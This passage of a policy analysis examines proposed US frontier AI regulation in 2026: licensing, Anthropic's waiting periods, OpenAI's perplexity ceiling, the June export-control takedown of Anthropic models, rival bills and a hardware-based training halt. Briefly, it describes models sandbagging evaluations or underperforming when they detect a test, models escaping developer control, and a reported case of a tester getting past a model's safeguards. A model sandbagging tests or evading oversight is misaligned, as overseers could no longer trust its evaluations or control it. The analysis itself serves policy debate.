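By August 2026 Sacks was calling what he thought Anthropic wanted "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while China's developers carried on. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or cover only the most advanced models. Kahn adds that most people want the state to license drivers, and that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though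 food-safety rules are easier for large chains to follow.

The opposite charge is that companies use their closeness to government to get weak rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart make this charge against Anthropic because of the draft bill it privately gave lawmakers. A company can seek weak rules and hinder competitors at the same time, because a weak national law that overrides stricter state laws saves the leading companies money and can still contain a requirement that challengers find hard to meet.

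### Evidence that could tell the charges apart

Motives are hard to prove. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site, Sacks himself has conceded that Anthropic's motives may be ideological. A sincere company can still profit from a rule, so it makes more sense to look at what companies ask for and what the rules do.

| Where to look | If leaders are shutting out rivals | If companies are weakening the rules |
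|---|---|---|
| Small developers | Have the same duties as large ones | Are exempt, but large ones have light duties too |
| Private lobbying by leaders | For costlier rules than they defend in public | For weaker rules than they defend in public |
| New competitors after a law starts | Fewer | About as many as before |
| Penalties | Fall mostly on smaller companies | Fall on hardly anyone |

Exemptions weaken Sacks's charge, at least for start-ups. If complying with a law cost every company $5 million a year, that would be 25% of revenue for a start-up that takes in $20 million, but less than 0.01% for Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was $65 billion in August. For a company at SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, the cost would be 1% of revenue.

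An approval queue is different because it delays releases. A company large enough to need approval but still behind the leaders could have a better model ready and be unable to sell it, while the leaders kept selling their old ones. Sacks's argument is most convincing on this point. It is weaker on China, which has required public chatbots to register with the authorities since 2023 and, as Kahn notes, has stricter rules than America on labelling AI-generated content.

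The leading AI companies' lobbying looks more like an effort to weaken regulation than to use it to keep competitors out. In May 2023, Altman told the Senate that the government should license the most capable models. Time magazine then revealed that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 not to classify general-purpose systems like GPT-3 as inherently high-risk, and the final AI Act did not. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and the governor vetoed it. The bill was stricter than SB 53 and covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. If such rules were mainly a way to keep competitors out, the leading companies should have supported it.

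Anthropic is a partial exception, since it cautiously supported SB 1047 after amendments. It was much smaller than Google or OpenAI at the time, so it was hardly protecting a lead. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group with more than $100 million that opposes strict state laws, whereas in 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. The request for an antitrust exemption fits Sacks's suspicion better than any of the safety laws do, because an exemption would let the leading companies agree among themselves.

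Broader studies suggest the same thing as these episodes but are less conclusive. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules with the wrong priorities. Fifteen described companies influencing which problems government takes up, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. These are opinions about influence and do not measure its effects. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted 158 organisations lobbying Washington on AI in 2022 and more than 450 a year later. American disclosure forms list the subject and the amount spent, but companies do not have to state what they asked for. If Congress published the draft laws and amendments that companies send to its members, outsiders could compare them with the companies' public promises.

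The laws' effect on competition is not yet known, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the RAISE Act has not taken effect.

### Waiving the rules under supervision

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under a regulator's supervision, with some of the usual rules waived. Britain's financial regulator opened the first well-known one in 2016. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that companies it admitted raised about 15% more capital over the next two years. This suggests that investors value the regulator's attention, though we can't tell from this whether customers were safer.

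In Braithwaite's terms, a sandbox belongs at the bottom of the pyramid. The company gets flexibility and the regulator gets a close look at a new product, as with the Californian manufacturer and its oil. This works only if the regulator watches the product and can bring back the rules when something goes wrong. Under the EU's AI Act, which follows this pattern, companies in sandboxes are not fined if they follow the authority's guidance in good faith, but they remain liable for any damage, and the authority can stop the test. Small companies get priority so that the sandbox does not become another privilege for the leading companies.

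The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, is more generous. A company could ask the White House science office to have federal rules waived or changed for an AI product. It would have to describe the risks and how it planned to control them, and it would remain liable for harm. Waivers would last two years and could be renewed for up to ten years in total. If the agency responsible for a rule did not answer within 90 days, the company would get its waiver. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the science office, which could overrule it.

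The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". The Center is a progressive think tank and was unlikely to support a bill by Cruz, but the bill's 90-day deadline is reason enough to worry. An agency with too few experts to judge an application in that time would grant it by default and then have to supervise the product. The power to overrule an agency also moves the decision from officials who know the rule to a political office that companies can lobby directly.

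The bill would have little effect on the training of frontier models, because federal law contains hardly any rules on training that could be waived. It would matter more for AI in medicine, lending and transport, where agencies already have rules that companies would like to escape.

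## Permission, thresholds and waiting periods

A licence is the reverse of a sandbox, because the company may not go ahead until officials agree.

### Licences

In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked for leading developers, published *Frontier AI Regulation*, the best-known proposal for licensing frontier AI. They argued that ordinary product rules suit these models badly because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to keep a released model from doing harm, and nobody can recall a model once copies have spread.

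"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" recommended that governments set safety standards, make developers register and report, and enforce the standards, either by empowering a supervisor to punish violations or by requiring licences. Its initial standards would require developers to assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, use the results to decide on release, and keep monitoring for new dangers afterwards.

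A government can require a licence to release a model, to train one, or both. At release, the regulator can test the finished model, but by then the company may have used it internally for months and thieves may have copied it. A training licence comes early enough to prevent that. But nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do, so the regulator has to judge the developer's security and procedures, along with a forecast of the model's abilities based on smaller models.

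When dangerous models are rare, most of the models that a regulator with imperfect tests refuses will be safe. Suppose that one model in 50 is dangerous, and that the tests catch 90% of dangerous models but wrongly fail 10% of safe ones. Out of 50 models, the regulator will refuse on average 0.9 dangerous ones and 4.9 safe ones, so about five refusals in six will be mistakes. Requiring approval can still be worthwhile, because releasing a dangerous model could kill people, which is worse than delaying a safe one. But the regulator will spend much of its time defending mistaken refusals against companies' objections.

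Licensing also takes a lot of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a weaker design. The American testing centre must evaluate each frontier model before release but cannot block the release, and the developer may release the model if the centre misses its deadline. This rule restrains developers only as far as the centre can keep up. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on pacing. If each had needed 30 days of one team's work, the centre would have needed three or four teams for Google alone. A developer could exploit the deadline by submitting several models at once.

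### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026 Amodei outlined a federal law for frontier developers, leaving smaller companies out. Diario TI summarises its five principles:

- Risk assessment. Developers would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start to train a frontier model or to use it internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
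- Embedded evaluators. Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
- A speed limit on self-improvement. For its first 60 to 90 days, a much more capable model could not help to advance later frontier models.
- Pacing. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

Rozenshtein (2026) recalls in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Amodei had already asked in June for a power to "block or deter deployment" of dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. Extending that power to training and internal use closes a large gap, because a company could otherwise keep a model that failed its tests and use it to help develop the next one.

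Amodei proposes pacing by capability as an alternative to a cap on compute. Officials can check a compute cap fairly easily by looking at chips and power bills, but it doesn't limit improvements that come from better methods. A capability threshold is more directly related to the danger but harder to measure. Amodei would let a qualified agency such as CAISSI set the thresholds, and he suggests no figures.

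The agency would need one scale for a model's capability and another for the safety required to match it. Benchmarks roughly measure capability, but nothing comparable exists for alignment, so the agency would probably settle for a list of required safeguards. A developer could then satisfy the list without making its model any safer.

Developers could also game the capability scale by giving testers a model without the software tools that make it most effective, or by training it to do badly on subjects testers are known to ask about. A model that detects a test might underperform even if nobody intended it to. The embedded evaluators would be the main protection against these problems, since they could compare the test results with the results the company's own staff get from the model.

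Mowshowitz supports testing and auditing but worries that they will have no consequences. He notes that the major laboratories already test their models and let outsiders test them, and he wants Anthropic to explain what would ensure that a bad result leads to action. The power to block a model is part of an answer, but without published thresholds, neither a company nor a court deciding whether the regulator acted fairly can tell which result would trigger a block.

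### What a waiting period can do

Recursive self-improvement is hard to prohibit because it is a matter of degree, as Amodei explains in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Developers have used models for years to filter training data and speed up the arithmetic on their chips. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which would build the next one, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon.

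With a waiting period, nobody has to decide how much help from AI is too much. For the first 60 to 90 days, developers may use a new model for anything except advancing capabilities, and safety work is exempt from the restriction. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. The wait gives people time to study a model before developers use it to build another, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.

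Anthropic is testing a 14-day waiting period. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports Amodei as saying that the company may lengthen it, and that even a short delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

How much a wait slows development depends on how badly developers need the newest model. Suppose that each generation takes 120 days to build and doubles capability, and that no work on the next can start until the newest model is allowed to help. A wait of w days then stretches each cycle to 120 + w days, and in a year capability grows by a factor of

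2^(365/(120 + w))

Without a wait, that is about 8.2. A wait of 14 days lowers it to 6.6, 60 days to 4.1 and 90 days to 3.3. These figures are an upper bound on the effect, because developers would carry on with the older model rather than sit idle.

If they can work with the older model at s times the speed they would have with the newest, they lose only 1 − s days of progress for each day they wait, so w in the formula becomes (1 − s)·w.

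| Speed with the older model (s) | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (upper bound) | 8.2 | 6.6 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| 1 (newest model not needed) | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

There is some evidence about the value of s. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, although Diario TI adds that the company withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. If METR is right, Anthropic would work at roughly half speed without AI. During a waiting period it would still have its older models, so s should currently be above 0.5. A 14-day wait would then have little effect, and a 90-day wait would lose most of the benefit it has in the upper-bound case. A wait would slow developers more if each new model became much better at research than the last,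 which is the situation in which Amodei most wants a way to slow development.

A company could also evade the rule. Amodei's legal version covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might split one doubling into four steps of 19% each and argue that none was significant. It might keep training a model for months to delay the start of the waiting period while its researchers used unfinished versions. It could also exploit the exemption for safety work, because a model that finds errors in training software for the safety team also helps everyone else who uses that software. An inspector could catch much of this by reading the records of who asked the new model to do what, but under Anthropic's voluntary wait, Anthropic makes those judgements itself.

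### OpenAI's ceiling

OpenAI proposes a limit on how capable AI may become. In their essay, published hours after Amodei's, Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could be uncontrollable if it were far beyond human understanding. They want developers to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human capabilities, and to loosen the limit as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold on the way to that limit.

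They would measure progress partly by perplexity. A language model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gives probability p₁ to the first token that actually comes, p₂ to the second, and so on through N tokens, its log-perplexity is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N

and its perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

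OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for this measure on 22 November and published the company's scores. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports them. The two middle columns below convert these scores, on the assumption that the logarithms are natural.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
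|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | A model that began to resolve open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | About 50% | Further transformative capabilities, by its forecast |

The model behind the original ChatGPT and one that does new mathematics differ by ten percentage points. A limit would therefore have to be very precise, and small measurement errors would matter a great deal.

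Perplexity appeals to OpenAI because it falls steadily as models improve, while developers often discover a skill only after building a model that has it. Pachocki concedes that the measure has several weaknesses. Developers train on different data and test on different texts, and OpenAI's scores come from internal code that no competitor can use. A perplexity score does not translate directly into performance on tasks. Nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach. And a model that reasons at length before answering becomes more capable without its perplexity falling.

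That last weakness is the most serious if the score is used to set a limit. A developer that reached the limit could stop lowering its model's perplexity but keep improving the model through reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better tools. OpenAI wants to combine the score with other evaluations, presumably for this reason. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind also say that a low score does not prove a model accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief says that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable.

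A ceiling also gives companies approaching it a reason to make their models look worse than they are, whereas companies normally want to do well on a test and may be tempted to train on the questions. A company near the limit could lower its score by choosing texts on which its model does poorly. A common test would prevent this if someone other than the developers chose the texts and kept them secret.

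OpenAI would tie the first threshold to monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing. Developers now rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. Pachocki expects that AI could produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring improves. In Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, he asks developers to commit to staying below a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

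Neither his post nor Altman and Brockman's essay gives a value for that limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the essay also doesn't say who would check compliance or what the penalty would be for breaking the rules. The only enforcers would be the other developers, who could do little in response except abandon the limit themselves.

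### The forced stop of June 2026

The United States has forced a developer to withdraw a released frontier model once, and it did so without any of these rules.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit new models voluntarily for testing 30 days before general release. Lawfare reports that he postponed an earlier order on the day he was due to act, after a call from Sacks, who purportedly warned that voluntary review could become licensing and give China the lead. The review period had reportedly been 90 days until companies lobbied against it.

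Anthropic gave the government a preview of its new model and cooperated on reducing the risks, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model emerging US rules impact global access to frontier AI* (2026). On 12 June, the Commerce Department still sent the company a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

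The department has not published its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks it most likely relied on export regulations under a 2018 statute. These rules cover technology as well as goods, and treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The department can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model.

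Rozenshtein finds the legal argument plausible for a model's weights, which are a piece of technology. The argument is weaker for ordinary use, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers while users send questions and get answers. The law has not traditionally treated such remote use as an export. The House passed a bill in January to change this.

The two sides also disputed the facts. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had got past Fable's safeguards and obtained help amounting to a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow weakness that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being labelled a risk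 to military supply chains, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Outsiders had no published standard or test result for judging who was right.

The order lasted 18 days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a select group of American companies and agencies on 26 June, and that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was back in public use around the world the next day. The EU had received access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but lost it within days.

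Chatham House criticizes the order as safety policy on two grounds. Restricting a model just before or after release does not slow development of the next one. A ban on foreigners also shuts out the safety institutes of allied countries, which leaves fewer people to find a model's faults.

The order resembles what Meyer and Sitaraman criticise in their 2025 article "Presidential Regulation", in which a president uses his own powers to regulate the economy in ways that Congress did not explicitly contemplate. Richard Murphy explains in a review for Jotwell that presidents like this approach because courts defer to them more than to agencies, especially in foreign affairs, and because the law on public consultation does not apply to them. They can also choose which experts and interests to hear. Meyer and Sitaraman's complaint about transparency, accountability and stability applies to both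 parties, and one of their examples is President Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to regulate AI.

Ramzanali and Lenhart apply the criticism to the June order, and most of it fits, because the order was secret, rested on disputed facts and ended through negotiation. It fits less well in one respect, because a department issued the order, probably under a statute, and a company could in principle have challenged it in court. But a company that would lose its best product for the length of a lawsuit has a strong reason to negotiate instead.

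Opponents of regulation disliked the order too. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute predicted that unexplained export controls would make companies hold back new models (R Street Institute, *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*). By late June, executives who had supported Trump because he promised to leave AI alone wanted formal rules, and some thought the improvised ones were worse than anything Biden had proposed (The Next Web, *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation*, 2026). Rozenshtein concludes that if the federal government intends to switch models on and off, Congress must give it standards and a procedure.

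### Two bills

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July after circulating a discussion draft in June. The bill would require outside evaluators for frontier developers and would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. In return, it would override state laws on frontier AI.

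On 16 October Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the two.

| | FRONTIER Act (July version) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Have to meet standards and obtain a licence | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
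| Stopping a dangerous model | The government can halt its deployment | The department has to persuade a federal court |
| Later rules | Broad power to make them | Almost none |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden | Overridden, together with state orders to suspend a model |

Under Anthropic's draft, a court in Washington, D.C. could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The judge would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluator's, and would have to consider how stopping the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*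 reports that no other federal agency or official could halt a model on its own.

Anthropic took the figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from Californian law, where they define the catastrophic risks that companies have to plan for and report on. Under the draft, the government would have to prove that harm on this scale was about to happen, which is a far harder test to meet. No known AI incident has come near either figure, so officials would have to base their case on a prediction.

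A higher standard of proof does reduce the number of safe models blocked by mistake. In the licensing example, five in six refusals were of safe models. If a stricter court blocked only 1% of safe models and half of the dangerous ones, about half of its orders would be against safe models, but it would let through half of the dangerous models, compared with one in ten under licensing.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said that reading the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objected that judges would weigh the harm of stopping a model but would not be instructed to weigh the harm of leaving it in use, and he thought the bill would protect the public less than existing law does. State courts can already order a company to stop doing something dangerous. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that eight states suing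 OpenAI have asked for such an order. They want OpenAI to stop testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, and not to build models capable of recursive self-improvement until it can ensure that they are aligned.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, was kinder. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, reprints his view that the bill was "pretty reasonable" and that its weakest parts had a serious motive. The powers to make rules and to order an emergency stop are the ones a president with a grudge against a company could most easily abuse, and Anthropic had just been through 18 days of that kind of treatment. Bullock also preferred the bill's provisions on auditors' access to information, but he saw no excuse for leaving auditors unlicensed, since they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

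Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power, and said the company was open to changing the thresholds. He said the draft would let a court halt a model's internal use as well as its release, which even Mowshowitz called a big improvement. He also said it would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If so, the government could repeat the June order, and Anthropic would have weakened the lawful process for stopping a model without preventing the government from improvising.

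### Floors and ceilings

Cimino called the draft's language on preemption "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Preemption, by which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, has divided Congress since May 2025, when the House passed a ban on nearly all state regulation of AI. The ban would not have replaced state rules with federal ones, and the Senate removed it. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* describes a second attempt that November, through the annual defence bill. In December 2025 Trump tried to restrain the states by executive order.

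Companies argue that they cannot follow 50 different sets of rules. This is a fair complaint about labelling or record-keeping, where states might make incompatible demands. It is less persuasive for safety tests, because a developer that meets the strictest state's standard will usually meet the others as well. Preemption can also make the law harder to update. Under Anthropic's draft, states could no longer strengthen the rules and the Commerce Department could not write new ones, so every improvement would need another act of Congress.

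A federal floor, unlike a ceiling, would let states set stricter rules. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei set out principles that called for a floor in most areas. He also insisted that companies that comply with the law should still be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points. Bullock remains sceptical and says that Anthropic's lobbying aims at minimal oversight, whatever its chief executive writes. The company could settle this dispute by publishing the revised draft.

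The elections of 3 November changed what Congress is likely to accept. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats against 173, and 56 Senate seats against 44. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also extend incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement.

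A bill to create an approval system would be hard to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoes the bill, they will need two thirds of both chambers, or about 31 votes beyond their own in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans want rules for AI, and Thune and Cruz have been drafting a Senate bill on catastrophic risks with Klobuchar. But an approval system that Trump thinks would slow AI development is unlikely to become law.

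States face fewer obstacles. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and won full control of six more state governments. As these states pass more laws, companies would gain more from a federal ceiling on state regulation, and the new majority in Congress would have less reason to grant one. Mowshowitz feared that the industry would seek the ceiling from the outgoing Congress, which sits until January.

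### Too slow or too weak?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, called Amodei's November essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He says Amodei worries about aligning AI but forgets about aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it down. He also thinks regulating companies with large legal teams lets them write the rules and keep everyone else out.

The June order shows that his first worry is justified. But officials issued it without a licensing law, so refusing to pass one does not stop them from taking a model down. Published criteria, a short deadline for giving reasons and a quick appeal to a court would restrain them more. Mowshowitz wants a procedure of this kind that lets the government take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some harm from frontier AI may be impossible to undo.

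The designs differ in their effect on monopoly. A licence protects incumbents if it costs a lot or takes a long time to get, and Le Pogam has a point about such licences. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier has the opposite effect, because the leader has to wait while its followers catch up. OpenAI's ceiling would also let followers catch up, but a group of leaders that set limits by agreement could choose ones that suit themselves.

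The advantage to followers becomes a drawback when they are in China. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and face no waiting period. In the upper-bound case, a 90-day wait per generation slows American developers to 57% of their former speed, and they lose their lead in 14 months. If the older model lets them work at half speed during the wait, the lead lasts about 22 months. With a 14-day wait, it would last nearly five years, even in the upper-bound case. Amodei relies on chip controls to slow Chinese developers, and Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

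Häggström calls Anthropic's 14-day waiting period so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that after six more generations of Claude, nobody will be able to stop AI from improving itself and taking control of the world. Six 14-day waits would give humanity 84 extra days. He considers even this optimistic, since there may be fewer than six generations left and developers may use the waits to prepare.

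His arithmetic gives a much better result for the law that Amodei proposes. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, within the year or two that Amodei says safety research needs. If developers can work at half speed with their older models, the time gained falls to between six and nine months. Either way, a 14-day wait only tests the procedure and should not count as a slowdown.

Häggström's deeper complaint is that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait until his competitors have to. He argues that somebody on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, unconditionally. Amodei presents the 14 days as an experiment that a law should extend to everyone. If Anthropic waited 90 days, a Google that sees "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in its own work would be free to overtake it. Häggström compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the edge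 of the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei wanted to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. He now thinks Amodei wants to slow only to 85, and says the driver should stop the car.

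## Stopping frontier training altogether

Stopping the car in Häggström's comparison would require every developer in the world to stop training more capable models. Governments would have to want this enough to accept inspections, and they would need some idea of the conditions for resuming training.

### The case for a full stop

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a one-sentence appeal. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* reports that the appeal asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do this safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon among the signatories.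 By that evening the institute claimed more than 15,000 signatures. One signatory explained in Asia Times that the appeal called for a global ban, whereas the 2023 letter had called for a temporary pause.

The statement mentions only superintelligence, so on a narrow reading companies could keep training the kind of model they train now. But nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce superintelligence, so the ban becomes a ban on frontier training. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) therefore call for limits well below the point of danger. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as Nate Soares does. They add that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which takes much more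 intrusive inspection.

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, argues that stopping too little would be far worse than stopping too much. Her argument doesn't require a high risk of extinction. If the risk is 10% and a stop would certainly prevent it, stopping is worthwhile as long as extinction would be more than nine times as bad as an unnecessary stop. If the stop had only a one-in-five chance of working, extinction would have to be more than 45 times as bad. Most people would agree that it is, if the stop lasted ten years. This is much less clear if an unnecessary stop might last for centuries, because future generations could then lose much of what they would lose through extinction. The argument therefore depends on whether governments could end a stop that turned out to be unnecessary.

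Supporters can also point to polls. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked about 2,400 American adults about a pause on certain large-scale AI research, and found 51% in favour and 25% against. That July, YouGov polled 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation. It found that 72% preferred to slow AI development down and 8% preferred to speed it up. The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults around the start of October 2025. Some 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is provably safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", according to a comment on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a forum post.

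The Institute ran this poll shortly before publishing its statement, and few people will choose an option that includes the word "unregulated". The 64% also combines people who want proof of safety first with people who never want superhuman AI. Rodriguez says that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but someone can think so and still want a better model next year. The polls are good evidence that Americans want more caution, but much weaker evidence that voters would accept ten years without a more capable model.

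### Making chips that cannot train

The quickest way for one country to stop training is to order companies to use all their compute to serve customers, which AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests as a stopgap. Such an order would not reassure a rival country, because a company that can train in secret might do so.

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other universities proposed building a halt to frontier training into the hardware. Three of them, the economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, summarise the plan in *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, published in Mint. They call it a "hardwired pause" and think it could last a decade or more.

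The plan relies on a difference between training a model and using it, called inference. During training, a chip has to work backwards through the model to find out how each weight contributed to an error, and then change the weights. During inference, it only has to read them. A manufacturer can therefore design a chip that is fast at inference and nearly useless for training. In the most restrictive version, the manufacturer builds the design and weights of one approved model into the chip. A few such chips exist. They are a poor investment while companies replace their models every few months, but they would stay useful for years during a pause.

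To begin the pause, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models, including the ones Nvidia now sells, and switch to inference-only chips. Meanwhile, owners would have to register their existing training chips, and inspectors would check that nobody was training on them. Governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones became plentiful. Some of the old ones could go to internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers would use them openly for declared work.

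Controlling the chip factories is the easiest part of stopping frontier training. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from a single German company, Zeiss. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) says that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory they need. It considers a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today. Inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips, so the rest of the chip industry could carry on, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, whose creators support a stop.

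Chips that companies have already bought are much harder to control, as *The Closing Window* (2026) also concludes in its survey of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Fithian is more confident. He told Nautilus that AI chips leave paper trails "a mile long" because businesses declare such expensive equipment to deduct it from their taxes. These records are a good way to find an American company's chips, but they are less useful for finding chips held by smugglers or hidden by a government, since neither needs the deduction.

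At first, a halt would depend mostly on the registered chips, because the inference-only chips meant to replace them are not ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of inference-only chips as "medium" and gives a timeline of one to four years. Some existing chips sold for inference, such as Amazon's Inferentia, can probably train models without much modification. Designers would therefore have to make the new chips deliberately bad at training, and owners would try hard to get around that.

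Reinforcement learning is a further difficulty. Much of this training consists of generating attempts at a task, which is inference, and the rest is updating the model's weights. A developer could generate the attempts on permitted chips and do the updates on a smaller hidden cluster. A chip with fixed weights would prevent this, because it couldn't run the updated model, but a flexible inference-only chip would not. Neither kind would stop a developer from making an approved model more useful with better tools and longer reasoning.

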